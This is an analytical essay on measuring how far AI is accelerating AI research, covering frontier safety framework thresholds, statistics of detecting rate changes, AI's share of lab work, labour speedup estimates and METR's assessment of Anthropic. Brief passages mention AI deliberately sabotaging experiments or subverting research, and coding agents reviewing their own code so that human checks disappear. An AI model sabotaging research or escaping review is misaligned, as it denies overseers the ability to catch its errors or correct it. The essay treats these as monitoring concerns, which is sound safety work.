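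Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a set of Critical Capability Levels. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and each level is the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. One group of levels covers machine-learning research. Version 3.1, from April 2026, puts this group in the same section as misalignment, the problem of AI pursuing goals that its developers did not intend, and sets out the company's responses under two headings, security and deployment. The obvious responses to a dangerous model, protecting it from theft and limiting who can use it, do not slow the research it does inside the company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version, describes it as an improvement but criticises its reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

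### What a level needs

A level is attractive because testers can measure it immediately, without earlier results or a baseline. If an index rises by 10 points a year and a single reading is typically off by 3 points, one round of tests shows where a model stands to within about four months of ordinary progress.

Anyone who sets the trigger at a level of ability needs a reason to think that the danger begins there. A low level, such as automating an entry-level researcher, could cause a false alarm. If chips are the bottleneck, thousands of artificial junior researchers would hardly change the pace of progress. A very high level could miss a large acceleration. Suppose AI does four-fifths of a laboratory's research work almost instantly and people do the rest. The work now takes a fifth of the time it used to, but a trigger that required AI to replace the whole research staff would not have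 been met.

A level can also be read quickly only if someone has said exactly how to test for it. Without that, a developer can run into the difficulty Anthropic had with Opus 4.6. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets passing scores for its automated tests beforehand, but a passing score indicates only that a model may have crossed a threshold, and the final determination rests on "holistic judgment".

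The rate of progress is the more direct measure of the danger, because faster progress leaves developers and governments less time to test each new model and prepare for what it can do. Anthropic says it watches AI research in particular because acceleration there could make every other threat in its policy, including biological weapons and sabotage by AI, develop very quickly. Acceleration could have this effect whether AI has automated all the research or only the part that was slowing the rest down.

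But the rate of progress alone doesn't measure how capable AI already is. A sudden doubling of the rate may be harmless if models are still weak, and strong models can become dangerous even when progress is no faster than usual.

### How long a rate takes to measure

The larger drawback of watching a rate is delay. Suppose an index of AI ability has risen 10 points a year for long enough that analysts know that rate exactly, and then it starts to rise 20 points a year. The analysts read the index every two months, starting on the day the rate changes, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points.

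Two months later the index should have risen by 3.3 points instead of 1.7. The difference is about half the error in a single reading, so the analysts cannot tell whether anything has changed. They have to collect more readings, fit a straight line to them and compare its slope with the old one. The uncertainty in that slope is its standard error:

> standard error = error in one reading ÷ √(sum of squared distances between the reading times and their average)

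Readings further apart in time give a more precise estimate of the slope, so the standard error falls quickly as the months pass. As a rule of thumb, analysts treat a difference as real when it exceeds two standard errors. Here the true difference is 10 points a year.

| Readings | Months since the change | Two standard errors (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 8 | 11.4 |
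| 6 | 10 | 8.6 |

The difference takes six readings, or ten months, to exceed two standard errors. By then the index has risen about 17 points, which would once have taken twenty months.

Ten months is also optimistic. The difference exceeds the bar on average, but unlucky readings can make it fall short, so the measured slope has only about a 63% chance of passing the test at ten months. The analysts need eight readings, or fourteen months, to raise that to about 95%. If they have to estimate the old slope in the same way, even the basic test takes seven readings on each side of the change, a full year before it and a full year after. The calculation also assumes independent errors. A flaw in the tests that shifted every reading by about the same amount would do little harm to the slope, but one that grew as models improved could imitate an acceleration or hide one.

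Monthly readings cut the delay in detecting a change from ten months to eight, less than one might expect. Halving the error in each reading cuts it to six. Analysts would rarely know the date of the change or the index's exact value on that date, but if they knew both, they could also detect the change in six months by measuring how far the index had moved from its old path.

A larger speedup is easier to detect. If the index began to rise by 50 points a year, five times the old pace, three readings over four months would be enough to show the change. But in those four months the index would rise by about 17 points, as much as it did in ten months at the doubled pace, so the alarm would come earlier but at the same level of AI ability.

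Companies can avoid some of this delay by acting on a forecast. Anthropic's threshold is met if the company observes "or expects" a doubling, so in principle it need not wait for ten months of data. But the decision then depends on a prediction that others can dispute, made by people who would rather not stop. OpenAI's condition instead requires the speedup to last for several months, which guards against mistaking one lucky release for a trend but adds those months to the delay.

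### Combining the two

A rule can test both the level of ability and the rate of progress, and its error rates depend heavily on whether it stops work when either test is met or only when both are. Suppose that in a given year each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm when there is no danger and a 20% chance of missing a real one, and that their errors are independent. If either test can stop work, the chance of missing the danger falls to 4%, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 19%. If both must agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1%, but the chance of a miss rises to 36%. In practice, the same benchmark scores would probably feed both tests, so their errors would overlap and either combination would change the error rates less than these figures suggest.

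OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's threshold both use "or" at the top level. For Anthropic, either full replacement of the staff or a doubled pace of progress is enough. But Anthropic's test for a doubled pace requires all four of these conditions: progress must be twice as fast as in the imagined AI-free case, twice as fast as the historical record, plausibly because of AI, and likely to accelerate further. If all four were true and the company had an independent 80% chance of recognising each, it would recognise all four only 41% of the time. Dropping the requirement for further acceleration, which is the hardest to establish, would reduce missed alarms but cause some unnecessary pauses.

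Another arrangement uses the level of ability to prepare for measuring the rate of progress. When AI passed a modest test of research ability, the developer would have to fix its baseline, submit to monthly readings and pay for tests accurate enough to halve the error. In the example, the monthly readings and smaller error would together cut the time needed to detect a doubling from ten months to five. A pause would follow only if the rate then crossed its own threshold. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has said that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences, though version 3.4 still has none for AI research. The choice of the early level would still be somewhat arbitrary, but setting it too low would only lead to some extra testing.

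## How much of AI research does AI do?

An early level could be based on AI's share of the research work at a laboratory. Companies already publish such figures, and a percentage is easy to write into a rule. But people draw opposite conclusions from these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who see the use of AI throughout the research process as evidence that full automation is coming, and others who consider it mundane.

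Part of the trouble is that a share has to be a share of something. Here are five ways to count one week's work at an invented laboratory:

| Quantity | What happened that week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | AI wrote 8,000 of the 10,000 lines added | 80% |
| Tasks | AI finished 6 of 20 tasks without help | 30% |
| Researchers' hours | Staff spent 200 of their 400 hours directing AI and checking its work | 50% |
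| Decisions | People made all 5 decisions about which experiments to run | 0% |
| Spending | Computing took $900,000 of a $1 million research budget | 90% |

A trigger set at half would have fired if measured by code, hours or spending, but not by tasks or decisions. The figures for hours and spending measure how people use their time and what the laboratory pays for, so readers can only infer from them how much of the work AI is doing.

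### Code

Companies mostly report how much of their code AI writes, which is easy to count. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only code merged to production, although experimental code is arguably closer to research. It also misses some of Claude's work, and other programs, rather than people, wrote some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude.

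Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but elsewhere the same essay gives the baseline as 2021–2025. The difference matters because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb. If it doubled in 2025, eight times the 2021–2025 average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. Anthropic says the multiple almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

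Together, the two figures suggest that AI's share of code could rise from almost nothing to 80% without AI taking over any of the code that people used to write, simply because AI wrote so much more. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800, with Claude writing 80% of them, the other 160 lines are still more than the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Some of those 160 lines, though, were probably also written by Claude or came from other programs.

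Google's figures have also risen quickly. AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024 and 50% a year later, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, and engineers review what it writes. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports the 75% figure, from April 2026, alongside a survey by the software company Sonar. The survey's 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two numbers can't be compared, because the survey used a looser definition, covered other workplaces and relied on people's own estimates.

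Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model shows that AI's measured share of the work depends heavily on what is counted. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The laboratory would therefore be above half under a trigger that counted the code AI wrote, but at about 12% under one that counted only the changes AI made without such help.

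### Tasks and hours

Writing code is only part of AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes an inventory of all the tasks involved, modelled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. O\*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything they do.

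Epoch AI's first version has more than sixty tasks in six categories:

- deciding what to work on;
- designing experiments and systems;
- building code and datasets;
- running experiments, training and hardware;
- analysing results;
- communicating findings and decisions.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it calls quite subjective.

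A trigger could use the percentage of tasks rated 4 or above, but that percentage depends on how finely someone divides the work. Suppose AI does 45 of 60 tasks, or 75%. If an analyst splits one of the remaining tasks into six, AI does 45 of 65, or 69%. If the analyst instead splits a task AI already does into six, AI does 50 of 65, or 77%. Epoch AI splits a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This rule is sensible for forecasting, but a developer and a regulator could apply it differently.

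OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this inventory to sort the tokens that the company's coding agents produce. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, technical help and monitoring runs notably so, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total. Token counts are a poor measure of influence, though, because a plan that redirects a month of experiments may fit on one page while the code to carry it out runs to thousands of lines. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence that they remain in charge.

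OpenAI also compares the hours worked by agents and people. In mid-August 2026, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. Agents therefore worked about three-quarters of the total hours, but did not necessarily do three-quarters of the research, because an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall from 3.1 to 1.55, although AI's contribution would be unchanged.

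When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. Counting all of these completed tasks would therefore give a total more than twice as high as counting only those completed without help. Whether an AI system can do research entirely unaided is a separate test.

### Fourteen metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics for tracking automated research. Seven of them bear directly on how much of the work AI does or how a laboratory relies on it:

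| Metric | How feasible it is | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys on AI use and time saved | High | People misjudge their own gains |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Staff may play it down |
| How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Company priorities also change |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Hiring may continue until automation is nearly complete |
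| How computing power is divided among uses | Moderate to high | More efficient models need less of it |
| Computing as a share of research spending | High | Larger training runs also raise it |
| What AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Approval may be a formality |

Three more concern ability and progress: scores on research tasks, comparisons between AI systems and teams that include people, and the fall in computing power needed for a fixed score. The other four concern oversight: whether a laboratory's safeguards catch deliberate sabotage in experiments, how AI behaves in tests for misalignment, how many defects its work contains, and how often it actually tries to subvert research. These matter for safety, but they don't measure AI's share of the work.

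Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together but do not set triggers based on them. Some metrics would suit a threshold better than others. Surveys are too subjective, and the number of human researchers may not fall until very late, because researchers become more valuable while they are still the bottleneck.

The share of spending is the easiest to calculate:

> capital share = computing costs for research ÷ all research spending × 100

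A laboratory's capital share, the fraction of its research spending that goes to computing, is easy to calculate because accountants already have both figures and tax rules define research spending. But a threshold based on this share alone would mostly detect changes in budgets and prices. If a laboratory spends $900 million on computing and $100 million on everything else, its capital share is 90%. If it spends another $1 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 95% with no further automation. If the original computing instead becomes half as expensive, the share falls to 82%, although AI is doing just as much of the research.

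How a laboratory divides its computing power is more informative. A laboratory that hands research to AI has to run its models internally, which uses more of its chips. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing this internal use with the computing power used to serve customers, which helps separate automation from ordinary growth. A regulator could set a threshold on the ratio, but it would have to adjust for models becoming cheaper to run and for changes in customer demand.

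The list of permissions could provide the clearest threshold, because it needs no percentage. For example, a trigger could fire when a laboratory first allowed AI to start a training run above a stated size without a person's approval, and the laboratory would know the date. But the laboratory could avoid the trigger by having a person approve everything, so an inspector would also want to know how long each approval took and how often the person refused. Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers spend their time, which could supply part of that evidence.

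Outsiders would see little of this without new rules. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics, such as AI's part in major decisions and the division of computing power. They also warn that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened.

### Why share is not speed

Even a perfect measure of AI's share would not reveal how much faster research had become. If AI accelerates part of the work and people do the rest at their old pace, the gain is:

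> overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share left at human pace + share accelerated ÷ its speedup)

If 80% of the work becomes five times faster, the work as a whole becomes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.16), or about 2.8, times faster. The formula applies if the steps are done one after another and nobody reorganises the work.

| Share of work accelerated | Overall speedup if that part is 5 times faster | Limit if that part takes no time |
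|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 100 |

If a tenth of the work still happens at human pace, research can speed up at most tenfold, however good AI becomes at the rest. When AI is very fast, the last few percentage points matter most. Raising AI's share of the work from 90% to 95% doubles the limit, and raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. Chan and colleagues make the same point about their metrics, noting that AI could do most research tasks while one human activity, such as choosing the direction of research, limited overall progress. Automating that activity could greatly accelerate progress but would barely change the measured share.

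These are labour speedups, so the progress multiplier would normally be smaller.

The formula implies that if AI's share of research is measured by time, that share can fall as AI gets faster. In a project that used to take 100 days, AI might do 80 days' worth of work in 16 days, while people take 20 days to do the rest. AI has taken over 80% of the original work but accounts for only 44% of the new 36-day schedule. If AI then becomes ten times faster, its part takes 1.6 days and its share of the schedule falls to 7%. With a trigger based on elapsed time, AI's share would therefore fall further below the threshold as AI improved.

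In practice, human review is one slow step. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and has an interest in that answer. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Handing review to the agents removes the bottleneck, but it also removes the main point at which a person would notice a mistake.

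Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity in ordinary software development by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not keep pace with activity either. If activity rose by the full 180% and AI did all the extra work, AI would account for 64% of the total, enough to set off a trigger set at half of all activity. AI research differs from ordinary software development, and a new training method may be worth more than many software releases. Still, the study is good evidence that a large increase in code does not mean an equally large increase in results.

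Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and says that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. Decrypt reported that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

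In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI was only offsetting a slowdown, which Anthropic's July revision excludes from its threshold. Checking this requires an estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

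### When the list of tasks changes

A fixed percentage also loses its meaning over time, because people stop doing the tasks that AI takes over and start doing others. Early programmers, for example, wrote machine instructions by hand. Compilers now produce nearly all of those instructions from readable code, but nobody calls programming almost fully automated, because programmers moved on to other work.

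The same thing is happening in AI laboratories. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also have new work directing agents and reading their logs. AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. Those fixes increase AI's share of tasks without replacing work that a person would have done that month.

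A drafter therefore has to choose which list of tasks to use. If the rule uses the tasks of 2024, AI's share may reach 100% while people still do essential work that the list leaves out. If it uses whatever researchers are doing at the time of measurement, AI's share may stay low indefinitely, since tasks leave the list once AI can do them. Updating the list every year avoids both extremes, but then 80% one year and 80% the next refer to different work.

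AI could also make some tasks unnecessary. Epoch AI gives the example of memos summarising results, which AI systems may not need if they can communicate in other ways. It adds that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which a task list based on human work would miss.

A rule could avoid the percentage by naming the steps that a person must still carry out, such as choosing research directions, approving large training runs and deciding whether to release a model. To take effect before the last human bottleneck disappeared, it would have to trigger a pause when AI took over the first of these steps. Inspectors would need a way to tell whether a person had really made a decision. One survey question that Chan and colleagues suggest comes close to testing this by asking whether staff adopted an AI system's recommendation without significant modification.

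## How much faster does AI make AI research?

Estimates of how much AI sped up research at Anthropic in 2026 range from less than 2 times to about 12 times. The estimates conflict less than the range suggests, because some measured how fast researchers worked and others measured how fast finished models improved. If a trigger required AI to make research "five times faster", a laboratory could meet it by one measure but not the other.

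### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

The speedup of algorithmic progress is how many times faster AI lets a laboratory find better training methods and model designs. It falls between the labour speedup and the progress multiplier. It is smaller than the labour speedup because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. The progress multiplier is smaller still because finished models depend on the supply of training chips as well as on better algorithms.

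In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked backwards from the progress multiplier to the labour speedup. She started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Cotra works there but did not take part in that assessment or see the evidence Anthropic kept confidential.

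Her first step is to ask how much faster algorithms must be improving. If the supply of training chips grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to provide all of the extra growth in effective compute:

> algorithmic speedup = 1 + (progress multiplier − 1) ÷ algorithms' share of earlier growth

In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, chips and algorithms each supply one tripling, so algorithms account for half of the growth. Doubling the pace would take four triplings a year. Chips would still supply only one, so algorithms would have to supply the other three, and the formula gives 3. If algorithms had accounted for two-thirds of the earlier growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

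The next step is from algorithms to labour. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, the economist's standard formula in which each input is raised to a power and the results are multiplied together. She gives labour and computing power for experiments equal weight, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. The labour speedup is then the square of the algorithmic speedup, or between 4 and 9. Other weights give quite different answers:

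| Labour's weight | Labour speedup needed for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| 0.55, suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt | 3.5 to 7.4 |
| One-half, Cotra's assumption | 4 to 9 |
| One-third | 8 to 27 |

If labour and chips can't replace each other at all, as in the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two models, no labour speedup can account for the extra progress. The table also assumes that researchers have no more chips for experiments than the old trend would have given them. If they have twice as many, tripling algorithmic progress takes a labour speedup of 4.5 instead of 9.

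The starting figure matters as much as the weights. Cotra infers that effective compute is growing twice as fast because a benchmark index is rising twice as fast. But part of that rise may come from Anthropic getting better at training for the benchmarks. If effective compute is actually growing only 1.5 times as fast, algorithms need to improve only 1.75 to 2 times as fast, and the labour speedup falls to between 3 and 4.

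Cotra's last step accounts for easy ideas running out. Faster progress uses them up faster, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at about the same rate as before, so the speedup from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the current speedup is about 10, which she calls very uncertain. She notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a speedup of about 12.

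A rough calculation shows how sensitive this step is. If tripling algorithmic efficiency each year used to require tripling research inputs, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then at twice the old pace both must grow ninefold a year. Hiring and new chips still supply a tripling, so AI must supply another. With labour at half weight, the labour speedup must then grow ninefold a year, or threefold in six months, so a speedup of 4 has to reach 12. At three times the old pace, a speedup of 9 has to reach 81 within six months, far more than even Anthropic's staff report. So if algorithms really are improving three times as fast, either ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than this calculation assumes, or extra chips are contributing.

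Cotra compares a tenfold labour speedup to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times the staff would achieve less, because people in a larger team duplicate each other's work and wait for each other. On Cotra's assumptions, a tenfold labour speedup is equivalent to "progress has doubled", although it sounds like a far more extreme condition.

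### What researchers report

The easiest way to estimate the labour speedup is to ask people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value, which most surveys don't distinguish. For speed, the median respondent said their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. For value, three questions about how much more useful work they produced with AI had median answers between 1.4 and 2 times.

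METR had expected a gap between gains in speed and gains in value, because people use AI for jobs they would not have done by hand. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive data display that would once have taken far longer but hardly matters to the project. This is a huge gain in speed but adds almost no value. Value is closer to what a trigger should measure, but people find it harder to judge.

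Even the value figures may be too high. Seven respondents put their gain at tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know its research on how people misjudge these gains, reported smaller gains than any other group. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

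Anthropic's internal surveys have been smaller. The ones it cited for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and for Claude Mythos Preview it polled 130 people on Slack. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report's survey results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR advises companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or people who study productivity instead of having researchers rate themselves.

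### Controlled trials

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial, which measures AI's effect on speed without relying on anyone's opinion. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, had them list tasks from their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR (2026), with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown no longer applies, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. But the developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which is still the best reason to distrust surveys.

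METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the trial and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained most.

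METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty, so the data left out these tenfold speedups.

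This is a serious problem for a trigger because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful, so trials will underestimate the speedup by more just when an accurate estimate starts to matter. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay. A laboratory could instead order its staff to take part, but this would slow half of the work it tested. Even a perfect trial of this kind would time separate tasks, so it would miss any gain or loss in choosing which tasks to do.

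### Counting output

Estimates based on researchers' output don't require volunteers. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has not helped with the other half, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives a labour speedup of √8, or about 2.8.

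Kwa finds a labour speedup between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved much of their time out of coding, so AI must have made each remaining hour of coding about 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they will have moved time into coding, so a fivefold gain per hour is enough.

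The estimated labour speedup depends heavily on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote more lines when they could use AI, 1.8 times as many by Kwa's very tentative estimate. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, and AI helps less with the most important code, the labour speedup falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

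Kwa uses Greenblatt's weights to convert this into overall progress. A labour speedup of 2.8 then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research requires a labour speedup of 3.5. That is below Cotra's range of 4 to 9, mostly because Kwa leaves out her first step, which accounts for better algorithms adding less to overall progress when training compute grows no faster than before. Including that step, with the same weights, raises the required speedup to between 5.3 and 7.4.

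Epoch AI tried to measure work rather than lines of code, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes added up to more than 24 hours of work. If the estimates are even roughly right, AI must have done part of that work.

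Another approach is to compare what it costs humans and AI agents to make the same improvement. METR (2026) estimated that in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR has begun setting AI agents the same problem to measure what an improvement costs when they make it.

### Public discoveries

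If AI makes research faster, discoveries should arrive more often. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines every public series METR could find for a change of slope around January 2026. The slope changed sharply for software vulnerabilities. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count went from 6 to 39 by early August. But many of the new vulnerabilities are minor, and the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly.

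METR judged that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, though the speedup was hard to measure. AI helped settle three problems from well-known lists. Mathematicians also posted about twice as many new combinatorics papers in July 2026 as in January, but the number of papers doesn't measure their value.

Improvement in algorithms is the closest public counterpart to AI research, and METR found no clear change in its pace. METR tracked seven series, including contests to train small models quickly and the strength of the chess program Stockfish, which has gained around 50 Elo points a year since 2013. AI had contributed to two of the seven, but progress did not visibly speed up in either.

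METR suggests several explanations, including that people spent far more money on using AI to hunt for vulnerabilities. Another is that laboratories have a strong reason to keep cheaper training methods secret. METR published the study on 14 August 2026, two days after its staff started work inside Anthropic. A trigger based on public algorithmic discoveries would have detected nothing that month.

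### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The remaining method is to plot models' scores over time and compare the recent slope with the earlier one. This captures every source of progress at once, as a progress multiplier is supposed to do. But the result depends on where the analyst starts the new trend. When Anthropic examined its own index, the AECI, in April 2026, it found that growth had sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.3 if it began one model later.

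METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure this speedup. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

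METR compared the growth of the AECI since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

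The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. It applies to well-specified tasks whose answers a program can check, and METR is unsure how far it carries over to messier work. Models are also approaching full marks on the benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

The estimate depended on which models METR could access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it was about 1.7 before METR could add Anthropic's newest internal models. An inspector who saw only released models would therefore have gotten a lower estimate. Mowshowitz also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the finding surprised at least some specialists.

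The drop to 1.4 with all developers included is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later climb look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Other companies may also have sped up less than Anthropic. Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration of its own research a few weeks earlier.

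Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence might help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Ben Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did state publicly that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

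The hidden evidence does not necessarily strengthen the conclusion. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. The public evidence for an acceleration is therefore fairly good, if imprecise, but the evidence about its cause rests almost entirely on METR's judgement.

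### Why attribution is harder

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR needed only scores and dates to measure the trend, but to measure AI's share it needed to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed over the same months without AI, which nobody can observe. A trial can't measure this either, because a laboratory will not make half its researchers work without AI for a year.

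AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI looked at four measures of AI ability in April 2026 and found that progress had sped up on three, but the cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which people had invented. METR likewise thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

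Companies also use chips for experiments, though, not just training. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company whose researchers had become much more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

The two figures may be further apart than the underlying views. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as fast, the laboratory also gives them four times as many chips for experiments, and Greenblatt's weights hold. Faster researchers alone would make algorithmic progress 2.1 times as fast, and extra chips alone would make it 1.9 times as fast. Together they make it four times as fast. This gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains because each change makes the other more valuable. AI is responsible for 38% of the total gain if the analyst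 credits the surplus to the chips, or 71% if the analyst credits it to AI. No further data would settle which is right. Someone could even credit AI with the whole gain, arguing that the laboratory would not have bought the chips for slower researchers.

A drafter could fix the attribution convention in advance, or could drop attribution and let the trigger respond to acceleration from any cause. Without attribution, a burst of hiring might set off a pause. Keeping attribution also has a drawback, as an example from Kwa shows. If computing power for research grew eightfold over two years while the labour speedup reached 3.5, research would run about five times as fast, but AI's own contribution would only just have reached a doubling.

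Better records would at least narrow the argument. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. It also said it would embed outside evaluators from several organisations. Ian Carlos Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported the company's initial figure for AI's share.

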